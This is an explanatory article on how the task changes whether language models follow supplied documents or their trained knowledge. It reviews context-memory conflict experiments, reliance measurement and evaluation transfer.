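# How the Task Changes Which Context Sources a Language Model Relies On, and What That Means for Evaluation Results

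## What it means for a model to rely on a source

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from everything before it. Each prediction depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on the input. In a working product, the input usually has several parts from different people and programs. A context source is any distinguishable part of the input, such as a standing instruction, a user's message, a web page or an image. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without finding it in the input.

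How much a model's answer depends on each source can change with the task, even when the facts in the input stay the same. This can be a problem for anyone who tests a model on one task and then uses it for another.

### The sources that can reach an answer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Tool messages contain the output of programs such as search engines, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. Any message may also include quoted text, images or audio. Users often cannot see the system and developer messages.

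OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that roles are ranked for cases where instructions from different parties conflict. System instructions outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's, while tool output, quoted text and images have no authority by default. This ranking determines whose instructions a model should follow, but not how far a fact on a retrieved page should outweigh a fact from training. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

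Retrieved pages mostly reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds documents and adds them to the input before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text generator with 400 million parameters, which they called "parametric memory", to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, which they called "non-parametric memory". Today's models are far larger, but this distinction still applies.

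Suppose a travel company runs an assistant with a system prompt (the operator's standing instruction) to answer only from the page supplied. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. The search step returns a page that misprints the year as 1899, but the model learned 1889 in training. Under that system prompt, 1899 is the correct response to the task, although it is factually wrong. If the company rewrites the prompt so that the assistant must check pages for errors, 1889 becomes the correct response, even though the page and what the model learned are the same.

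### Reliance as a counterfactual

Reading the answer seldom reveals where it came from. An answer of 1899 points to the page, because the model would hardly produce that date otherwise. Had the page been right, an answer of 1889 would have told us nothing. The remedy is to run the model again with one source changed and compare. Reliance is the size of that difference:

R(s, T) = E[Y | T, s as given] − E[Y | T, s altered or removed]

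Here s is the source and T the task. Y is an outcome the tester picks beforehand, for instance 1 if the answer is 1899 and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many test items and, since a model's output can vary, over repeated runs. The rest of the input stays the same. The comparison comes from causal inference. *MindCraft* (2025) takes it from Judea Pearl's work and illustrates it with a film review, replacing "great" with "terrible" and leaving the other words alone to see whether the predicted sentiment turns negative.

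An early test by Lewis and colleagues fits the formula. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, first with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then with one from 2018. For the 2016 leaders, accuracy was 70% with the 2016 index and 12% with the 2018 index, a difference of 58 points. For the 2018 leaders, it was 68% with the 2018 index and 4% with the 2016 index, a difference of 64 points. Only the index had changed, so the system relied mostly on the index for these questions.

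The formula leaves the tester some choices, and each affects the result. Removing a page measures the effect of having the page at all, while correcting its date measures the effect of that particular date. Changing how a claim is worded measures the effect of its presentation. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a false claim fixed (that grass is purple) and changed only its stated authority, from "definitely" to "an unverified rumor". Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the false color on 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones. A single figure for "reliance on the page" would combine the effect of the claim with the effect of its wording.

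How much a model appears to rely on a source also depends on which outcome the tester measures. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted one word at a time from a model's context and recorded how the probabilities of the next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most likely next word. A tester who scores only final answers will miss many such shifts, but one who scores probabilities will find some reliance on almost everything and will need a threshold for what counts.

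Asking a model what it used is easier than rerunning it with parts of the input removed, but its answers can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues took the words whose deletion had changed a model's prediction and asked the same model whether deleting each one would make a difference. Depending on the dataset, the two Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of these words, and the two Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. Human judgment of relevance is no substitute for rerunning the model either. For one of the models, annotators reviewed 150 influential words that the model had dismissed and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. These tests covered single words, and a model might report more accurately on a whole document, but the default should be to rerun the model rather than rely on its report.

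### When the task changes the number

A model's reliance on a source s is task-dependent when R(s, T1) differs from R(s, T2) even though the source has the same content in both tasks. Suppose a tester has 100 pages, each with one misprinted date, and counts how often the model gives the misprint.

| Task | Gives the misprint, page present | Gives the misprint, page removed | R |
|---|---|---|---|
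| Answer from the page | 90 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.88 |
| Answer from your own knowledge | 35 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.33 |
| Answer from the page, choosing among four printed dates | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.70 |

Reliance falls by 0.55 from the first task to the second, although the pages and stored facts are the same. The multiple-choice version shows why the subtraction is necessary. Its raw rate is the same as the first task's, 90 in 100, but with the list of options the model gives the misprint in 20 of 100 cases even without the page. Comparing only raw rates would miss this difference. The answer format explains the drop in reliance from 0.88 to 0.70, which a reader might otherwise attribute to the task.

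A model's parametric knowledge can also vary with the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that models encode an individual fact partly in task-specific ways, instead of drawing on one shared store. A model might then follow a page more often on one task because the page influences its answer more there, or because it is less able to recall the fact. Measuring how often the model gives the true date on both tasks with no page present helps to separate these explanations.

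Most of the fall from 0.88 to 0.33 is a called-for shift, meaning a change the tester wanted. The instruction changed from using the page to ignoring it, so a model that follows instructions should rely on the page less. The remaining 0.33 is a leak, because the page still affects the answer after the model is told to ignore it. A leak can also happen in the other direction, when a model told to use only the page answers from memory.

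Both kinds appear in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), a conflict experiment that tested the same contradictions under several tasks. Told to use only its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 for accuracy on multiple-choice questions when the passage agreed with what it had learned, and 33.7 when a plausible passage contradicted it. Told to use only the passage, it lost about 31 points when the passage was implausible and contradicted what it had learned. Some of the errors may be wrong options that came from neither source, but a 55-point drop caused by text the model should have disregarded is hard to attribute to noise.

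A tester who reports only that "reliance varied with the task" doesn't separate good behavior from bad. A model can fail by ignoring a document when the task calls for it, or by relying on one when the task doesn't. These failures need different remedies, since anything that makes a model follow documents more closely in general will reduce the first and probably worsen the second.

### Presence, agreement and cause

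A document's presence in the input or its agreement with the answer isn't enough to show that a model relied on it, though people often infer reliance from either. Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Hemingway with five retrieved documents, one of which mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and another *A Farewell to Arms*. As the system began each title, it gave most of the weight to the document that named the book. After the first word, the weights evened out. When the researchers gave the opening of the first title to a generator with no documents, it completed the title. So the document probably helped to select the book, while memory could supply the rest of the title, even though the document was present and matched the output throughout.

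The same gap affects a figure that looks like a direct measure of reliance. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave nine models up to 50 short factual sentences from Wikipedia and the request to "tell me about" the topic. They split each response into single facts and checked which ones followed from the supplied text. With the longer contexts, about 70% did. They counted these as contextual knowledge and the other 30% as parametric. In one example, GPT-4o repeated from its context that the Boeing 717 has two engines, which counted as contextual, and added that it seats up to 117 passengers, which counted as parametric. But a model that knows the seating capacity very likely also knows the number of engines, so a fact counted as contextual may also be in the model's memory.

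Tao and colleagues also ran the models with no context, and on the topics they compared, the content was much the same. They used these runs to confirm that the models' memory agreed with the text, as their design required. Subtracting what the models produced without context would have come closer to measuring reliance. The 70% measures agreement, and an unknown part of it would have appeared without the text. The supplied sentences clearly had an effect, since the amount of added material fell sharply once the models had even a few of them, but the split between the two categories doesn't measure how large that effect was. For the same reason, attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the context contributed to a response, need to be checked by removing those parts and seeing how the response changes.

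Information can be present in a model's internal activity, as it can in the input, without determining the output. Shih and colleagues could read a claim's stated authority from a model's internal activity almost perfectly when they moved between questions about countries and questions about states. But intervening on that signal at any single layer had little effect on which source the answer followed.

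### What one benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. It also fixes one task and one arrangement of sources, though its makers may not realize it. Readers then take the score to show a property of the model, such as skill with documents or a tendency to make things up.

Whether the score supports that interpretation is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity, 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Validity is hard to establish partly because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model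 evaluations* (2026) points out, nobody can measure a capability directly, the way they can measure height. Researchers have to infer it from several tests that agree with each other and diverge from tests of other abilities. By that standard, a model "relies on its context" only if the reliance shows up on more than one task.

A single score can hide differences in how well a model uses each source. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately on questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, and long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had similar averages, 52.0 and 51.3. But o3 scored 57.1 to Opus's 30.6 on questions answered from memory, and 36.2 to Opus's 62.1 on supplied documents. A buyer who chose by the average could easily pick the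 weaker model for their task.

These figures are accuracies, measured on different questions for each source, and the memory questions were filtered to keep the hard ones. Cheng and colleagues did not remove the document to see what changed. Their results therefore show that performance differs with the source and the kind of question, but they cannot show task dependence in the strict sense.

Evaluation transfer is the degree to which a result measured in one setting predicts behavior in another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats this as a question of external validity, to be tested across prompts, tasks, model families and model versions. It gives an example of failed transfer, in which language-model agents reproduced human behavior in ultimatum games and the Milgram obedience experiments but not the wisdom of crowds, which depends on many people making independent errors. In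 the invented table above, a tester who expected the first task's result of 0.88 to hold on the second would be wrong by 0.55.

To predict whether that will happen, testers first hold a contradiction fixed and change only the task. They also need to check the wording, the order of the conversation and the familiarity of the facts, because the effects of these can be mistaken for effects of the task. For ordinary answers, which involve no planted contradiction, they need attribution methods and a way to separate what the context supplied from what came from the model's training. They then need to replace the constructed passages with documents that a search step returns. Biologists have long set cues against each other in animals, and their experience is relevant to similar tests of models that take images. Testers can use all these results to decide whether a score from one task carries over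 to another, and how much of the evidence supports that decision.

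## Changing the task while the conflict stays the same

Most earlier studies of context–memory conflict used only one kind of task, answering questions from a supplied passage, where following the passage is always correct. *Untangle the KNOT* (2024) varied how much reasoning a question about conflicting facts required, from copying out a fact to working out an unstated chain of steps. Sun and colleagues (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) kept the facts and passages the same but varied the task, and with it which source the model was supposed to use.

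They tested the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B, OLMo2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The number before the "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

### Finding out what a model already accepts

To contradict a model's parametric knowledge, researchers first need to know what it contains. Sun and colleagues started with two existing collections, ConflictQA and WikiContradict, in which each question has at least two acceptable answers and a passage supporting each one. They showed the model a question with one of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only yes or no. They repeated this with several wordings, always taking the model's most probable response to avoid random variation. They kept a question only if the model accepted the same answer every time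 and rejected the alternative.

The running example is the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model accepts that boulders from an asteroid impact made them, that is its stored answer. The stored answer doesn't have to be true, and the collections also treat the competing answer as acceptable, so a "correct" response on a memory-only task means one that matches what the model accepted earlier.

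The filter left 7,250 of roughly 13,670 questions for GPT-5.2, 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, 4,250 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2,893 for Mistral-7B, 456 for OLMo2-13B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. Each model was tested on a different set of questions, so a gap between two models' scores may come partly from the questions. OLMo2-7B's set is also so small that a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

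Yes/no questions also invite sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user proposes. The filter handles the simplest case by dropping any question for which the model accepts both answers. That may be why so few questions remained for OLMo2-7B, although the filter also drops questions for which a model rejects both answers. The filter can't detect a model that agrees with one answer under every wording because that answer sounds more authoritative. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced sycophancy without eliminating it, and they treat the remaining questions as a lower bound on what each model has learned.

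One alternative is to ask the question with no passage and no proposed answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) used this method, which gives the model nothing to agree with but can record a guess as a belief. On one set of questions about news articles, between 78% and 82% of the three models' answers disagreed with the document, and many of those were probably guesses.

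### Passages that agree or contradict

Each remaining question has an agreeing passage, which supports the stored answer. The plausible contradiction is the passage in the collection that supports the competing answer. In the Phobos example, it attributes the grooves to the gravitational pull of Mars. For the implausible contradiction, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the agreeing passage to give an answer that defied common knowledge or basic logic. In the same example, the rewritten passage attributes the grooves to a dance party held by tiny aliens.

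Most of the implausible passages are probably less extravagant than that, because the instructions to GPT-4o ruled out anything that read like science fiction and called for text that could trick an average person. One example in those instructions has the United States Navy adopting a torpedo in 1752, when the real date was in the 1890s.

GPT-4o and a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 then answered each question from its passage, and a question stayed only if both gave the intended answer. This check removed at most 38 questions for any of the open models. People also reviewed 30 random items for each model they checked and found no errors. The passages therefore appear to support the intended answers.

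The two kinds of contradiction may differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones and was also instructed to remove any explanation from the original passage, so a model might respond to the style or the missing explanation rather than to the implausibility. Comparing the agreeing passages with the plausible contradictions is safer because both came from the collections. Sun and colleagues add that a model may do better on text written by a similar model, a concern that applies most to GPT-5.2, which has the same maker as GPT-4o.

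### Five tasks and their correct answers

The table shows what counts as correct when the model accepts the boulder explanation and the contradicting passage describes the dance party.

| Task | Instruction | Correct answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about the party | F1 |
| Context-only | Answer only from the passage | The party | Accuracy |
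| Memory-only | Ignore the passage and use your own knowledge | The boulders | Accuracy |
| Combined | Use your own knowledge together with the passage | Both | F1 |
| RAG | Answer from two passages, one agreeing and one contradicting | Both | F1 |

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes context-only and memory-only tasks as presenting the same conflict but requiring opposite behaviour.

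In the extraction task, the model writes out a sentence. The other four tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options. Sun and colleagues chose multiple choice after finding that a language model grading free-text answers was itself swayed by what it had learned.

F1 gives credit for partly correct responses. It combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct answers that the model gave:

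F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If both the boulders and the party are correct and the model names only the boulders, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. The model has missed the conflict but still scores 67 out of 100, whereas it would score 0 on accuracy. A ten-point fall in F1 is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point fall in accuracy, and comparing extraction with memory-only tasks can show the direction of a difference but not its size. Context-only and memory-only tasks are the best pair to compare because they have the same options, format and metric.

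### How the scores changed

Contradictions did little harm to extraction. For the five open models, replacing an agreeing passage with a plausible contradiction changed F1 by −3.7 to +11.8 points. Implausible contradictions raised F1 for all five, by 2.8 to 19.9 points, with the largest rise for OLMo2-7B, which had 177 questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that a statement that contradicts common knowledge is easier to pick out. GPT-4o may also have written clearer answer sentences than those in the original passages.

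Extraction is useful mainly as a control. The models could find the contradicting answer in the passage, so when they fail to use it on another task, it is probably not because the passage was unreadable.

The table below gives accuracy on the two tasks that can be compared directly. For GPT-5.2 on context-only tasks, Sun and colleagues report only the difference in accuracy between agreeing and implausible passages.

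| Model | Context-only, agreeing | Context-only, plausible | Context-only, implausible | Memory-only, agreeing | Memory-only, plausible | Memory-only, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
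| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

On memory-only tasks, a plausible contradiction lowers all six models' scores sharply, and an implausible one lowers them less. GPT-5.2's score drops 55 points when the contradiction is plausible and about 17 when it is implausible, so the plausible passages influenced its answers more. *MillStone* (2025) reports that in ConflictBank, an earlier dataset, reasonable-looking conflicts also confused models more than explicit factual errors did.

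The context-only results are less regular. Plausible contradictions lowered the score of every open model, which is consistent with memorized knowledge influencing the answers. But Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B scored higher with implausible contradictions than with plausible ones, while Qwen2.5-14B scored much lower. If models simply followed less plausible passages less often, all five should have scored lowest with the implausible ones.

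On context-only tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues describe this as the largest gap of any model, but in their own scores Qwen2.5-14B lost 46 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 36. GPT-5.2 did have the largest drop on memory-only tasks, 55.5 points, but it also started from the highest score. OLMo2-7B lost a larger share of its score, 79% compared with GPT-5.2's 62%. The results show that conflict still lowers the scores of a much stronger model, but not that it affects stronger models more.

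Some of the errors have nothing to do with conflict. On context-only tasks where the passage agreed with its memory, OLMo2-13B scored 25.9, about what guessing among four options would get. It probably had trouble with the instruction or the format. The instructions also let a model list several options, and a response with the correct letter and an extra one is wrong under accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B scored 76.7 for accuracy on memory-only tasks with agreeing passages but 86.9 for F1, so it probably lost some points this way.

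### Did the instruction change the answers?

These scores show that the same passage can help on one task and hurt on another, but that alone doesn't show that reliance on the passage changed. A model that always followed the passage, whatever its instructions, would do very well on context-only tasks and very badly on memory-only ones.

The published scores allow a simple check. Let C be a model's context-only accuracy with a given kind of contradiction, which is the share of questions on which it gave the passage's answer. Let M be its memory-only accuracy with the same kind of contradiction, which is the share on which it gave the stored answer. If the instruction had no effect, the model would give the same responses on both tasks. No response can match both answers exactly, so in that case

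C + M ≤ 100

If the sum is above 100, the instruction changed some of the answers. A lower sum doesn't rule this out, because the model may have responded to the instruction and also made many other errors.

With plausible contradictions, the memory-only and context-only scores sum to 95.9 for Qwen2.5-14B, 95.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 60.8 for OLMo2-7B, 47.6 for OLMo2-13B and 46.9 for Mistral-7B, all below 100. With implausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-7B is the only one of these five models whose sum exceeds 100, at 105.1. GPT-5.2's sum almost certainly does too. It scored 71.8 on the memory-only task, so a context-only score a little over 28 would be enough, and it would reach that if its context-only score with agreeing passages was above about 59.

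So there is good evidence of task dependence in the strict sense for GPT-5.2 and some for Qwen2.5-7B. For the other four models, accuracy can't show whether it exists. Counts of how often each model chose each option would show this, and any repeat of the experiment should report them. It should also include a run with the four options and no passage, which this experiment lacked.

"Task" also has a narrow meaning here. Context-only and memory-only tasks use the same question and format and differ in one instruction. The comparison is therefore well controlled, but it shows little about how reliance differs between, say, summarizing a report and writing software. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) extended conflict experiments to code generation and found that models relied more on parametric knowledge when the tasks were easier. Difficulty may therefore matter as well as the instruction, but Sun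 and colleagues did not vary it separately.

### When both answers are correct

In the RAG task, the model receives an agreeing passage and a contradicting one, with an instruction to cover all the passages in its response, even if they conflict. The table lists F1 and exact match, which is the percentage of responses that named both correct answers and nothing else. Sun and colleagues do not report exact match for GPT-5.2.

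| Model | F1, plausible | F1, implausible | Exact match, plausible | Exact match, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.3 | 46.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 60.9 | 65.8 | 0.4 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.2 | 54.4 | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 67.1 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7 | 66.6 | – | – |

A model that names only one of two correct answers every time gets an F1 of 67, so a score near 60 can make a model look more successful than it is. The open models earned most of their credit by finding one answer, since the exact-match columns show that they rarely gave both.

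All six models had a higher F1 when the contradicting passage was implausible. In the published paper, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't simply rely on the more plausible text. In an earlier version, they read the same pattern as a preference for the more plausible passage. F1 can't show which reading is right, because it gives equal credit for either answer.

With plausible contradictions, the models gave only the stored answer in 37.4% of their errors, only the contradicting answer in 23.1% and neither in 39.4%, averaged across models. They thus favored the stored answer, which had the support of both a passage and their training, over the contradicting one.

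On the combined task, the open models named both answers at most 2.1% of the time with plausible contradictions. This low rate may not show a serious failure, because the instruction was ambiguous. It told the model to combine its knowledge with the passage, but also said that the passage might be unreliable and to give several options only if the model considered several correct. The scoring would penalize a model that reasonably judged the passage wrong and gave only its stored answer, so testers who want both answers should ask for both.

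### Adding reasons or repeating the passage

People often accept a surprising claim more readily when it comes with an explanation. To test whether this is also true of models, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o add to each plausible contradiction an explanation of why its answer was correct and the stored answer was not. One original passage said in a single sentence that many residents of the village of Kodimunai worked in fields such as IT, medicine and trading, which contradicted the stored answer, fishing. The new version described rising education levels and better links to nearby cities, and said that these jobs had therefore displaced fishing.

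| Model | Context-only, plain | Context-only, with rationale | Memory-only, plain | Memory-only, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 85.5 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the five models improved on context-only tasks, and all five got worse on memory-only tasks. Making a model follow documents more closely should have this effect, because the passage's answer is correct on context-only tasks and wrong on memory-only ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rationale raised context-only performance by 15.3 points and lowered memory-only performance by 21.6.

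A developer probably wants a model that follows or ignores the passage as instructed. By that standard, the rationale made four of the five models worse, because their C + M fell. Only Mistral-7B's sum rose, by less than two points. A developer who tested only context-only questions would miss this and conclude that rationales help the model use its documents.

A passage with a rationale is also longer, and length alone could have an effect. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the plain passage until it was about as long as the version with a rationale. They report that repetition helped on context-only tasks about as much as a rationale did, or more, and did less harm on memory-only tasks. However, their abstract lists both repetition and rationales as harmful when a task calls for parametric knowledge. The two statements are compatible if repetition does some harm, but less than a rationale.

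On the RAG task, repeating the contradicting passage raised the share of errors that gave only the contradicting answer from 23.1% to 48.1%. The rationale left that share almost unchanged, at 23.2%. Sun and colleagues connect the effect of repetition with majority bias, a tendency to give whichever answer appears most often in the input. A search step that returns five copies of one press release could produce the same effect, even though the extra copies add no new evidence.

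The repetition control accounts for length but not for who wrote the text, because GPT-4o rewrote the passages with rationales while the repeated passages kept their original wording. Showing that the reasons themselves mattered would also require a GPT-4o rewrite of the same length that restated the claim without explaining it.

### Confident questions and stronger instructions

Because the models made many errors even with agreeing passages, Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the questions that a model had answered correctly with those passages. They report the same overall trends. This selection sets the score with agreeing passages to 100 and counts lucky guesses as knowledge, so part of the drop in the other conditions would occur even if the contradictions had no effect.

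The published figures for this analysis also look like running averages. OLMo2-7B's scores on three of the tasks are 100, 50.0, 33.3 and 25.0, which are the running averages of 100, 0, 0 and 0. The main results in the earlier version have the same problem. There, Mistral-7B scores 46.9 on context-only tasks with plausible contradictions, which is the average of the 65.3 and 28.5 in the published paper.

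If this reading is right, the separate scores can be recovered. Mistral-7B's memory-only score would be 27 with plausible contradictions, not the printed 63.5, and 50 with implausible ones. The order matches the full results, so the trend still holds, but the printed values should not be quoted as scores.

A model might also fail because the instruction was too mild. Sun and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B with three strengths of wording, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use." Compared with neutral wording, the strongest wording raised Mistral-7B's average score across all tasks and passages from 46.5 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. Firmer wording did not stop plausible contradictions from hurting Mistral-7B on memory-only tasks, where they lowered its score by 29 to 32 points at every strength.

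Sun and colleagues conclude that the relative pattern holds at every strength. For Mistral-7B on context-only tasks, the pattern is the same across the three wordings but is the reverse of the one in the main experiment. In the main experiment, the model scored 65.3 with agreeing passages and 28.5 with plausible contradictions. In the strength test, with the neutral wording, it scored 44.8 and 57.5 respectively, although the task was nominally the same. A tester who compares two tasks therefore needs to know how much a score can change when only the wording of the prompt changes.

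## How wording, conversation order and familiar facts alter the result

The wording of an instruction is one of the choices that can change the result of a conflict test and be mistaken for a property of the model. The oldest disagreement in this research comes from another choice, the method of producing false passages. Researchers found in 2021 that models often kept the answer they had learned in training, but another group found in 2023 that models mostly followed the document.

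### Edited passages and newly written ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made false passages by editing true ones. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same kind. In one edited passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered Germany. Their main model was T5, a text generator that they had trained further on a question set called Natural Questions. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, and then calculated a memorization ratio:

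M = o / (o + s)

The ratio compares the share of responses that give the original answer with the share that give the substitute. It was 29.5% on questions from T5's training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in that set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. T5 therefore gave the original answer mainly when that answer had occurred in its training set.

The ratio also depended on the model's size and training data. On familiar answers, it rose from under 15% in the 60-million-parameter version to at least 50% in the 11-billion-parameter one. It was also higher when the training passages were less relevant to the questions. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The ratio excludes the many responses that matched neither answer. In a sample of 40 of these, a fifth referred to one of the two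 answers in slightly different words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which the exact-match scoring had missed.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that replacing the answer in a passage leaves clues to the original. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington, and ChatGPT answered Washington. They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage to support each false answer. They had first asked the model under test each question without a document and recorded its answer and the background it gave. They dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background, and a separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The model under test then chose between its earlier answer,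 the false answer and "uncertain".

The same eight models tended to keep their stored answers when given edited passages, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, but mostly switched when given newly written ones. On PopQA, a set of questions drawn from the public database Wikidata, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% when it was given two written passages supporting the false answer, and the eight models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On yes/no questions requiring several steps of reasoning, the range was 2.6% to 44.9%.

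This is better evidence than a comparison of the two papers, because they also differed in models, training and answer formats. The same model can appear to keep its original answer or adopt a false one depending on how the tester produces the false text. Coherence may not fully explain the difference, because ChatGPT's passages also contained made-up evidence. One gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited an official government website.

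Adding a passage that supported the stored answer changed the result again. With one supporting and one contradicting passage, the memorization ratio was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. PaLM2's ratio was 38.6% with the supporting passage first and 72.2% with the contradicting passage first, while GPT-4's differed by less than two points. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time instead of 56.7%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

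### Committing to an answer before the document arrives

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, tests newer models with a false document that is a single confident sentence. For example, Gus Trikonis directed the film *Supercock*, but the sentence names David Nutter as the director. Jeripity Venkata drew each false answer at random from entities of the same type, and put 450 PopQA questions to five models with no system prompt. The table describes the prompts.

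| Arrangement | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The question |
| Document alone | The false sentence, then the question |
| Reminder | A statement that the model had earlier given its baseline answer, then the false sentence and the question |
| Commitment | The question and the model's baseline answer as earlier messages, then "New source disagrees.", the false sentence and the question |
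| Document instruction | An order to use only the document and no prior knowledge, then the false sentence and the question |
| Own-knowledge instruction | An order to use its own knowledge and not the document, which "may contain errors", then the false sentence and the question |

The next table gives the context-following rate, in percent, for the arrangements that don't tell the model which source to use. The document-alone figures for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick are averages of the published rates for three groups of questions.

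| Model | Document alone | Reminder | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

A tester who used only the first arrangement would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts nearly anything a document states. After the model has answered once, its acceptance rate drops by 14 points on the same questions with the same false sentences. A reminder containing the same earlier answer has no such effect on GPT-5.5. Jeripity Venkata infers that the closed models treat a reminder as a claim by the user, whereas a real earlier answer makes their stored knowledge compete with the document.

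There are at least two other explanations. The commitment prompt includes a statement that a new source disagrees, and the reminder does not, so that statement may account for some of the drop. The model's earlier answer is also now part of the input, so a model that repeats it may be relying on the conversation rather than on its parametric knowledge. Planting a false answer in the model's earlier message would help to distinguish between these two sources. If the model repeated the planted answer as often as its own, it would be relying on the conversation.

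DeepSeek V3's large drop is also harder to interpret, because after commitment 25.5% of its replies gave neither the document's answer nor the stored one. It kept the stored answer only about 21% of the time.

### Facts the model knows better

Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three groups of 150 by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views: 27 to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 to 492,490. With the document alone, every model except Llama 4 Maverick followed it at least 94% of the time in all three groups. Llama's rate fell from 94.7% for the least viewed subjects to 72.0% for the most viewed. After commitment, popularity strongly affected four of the five models.

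| Model, after commitment | Least viewed | Middle | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
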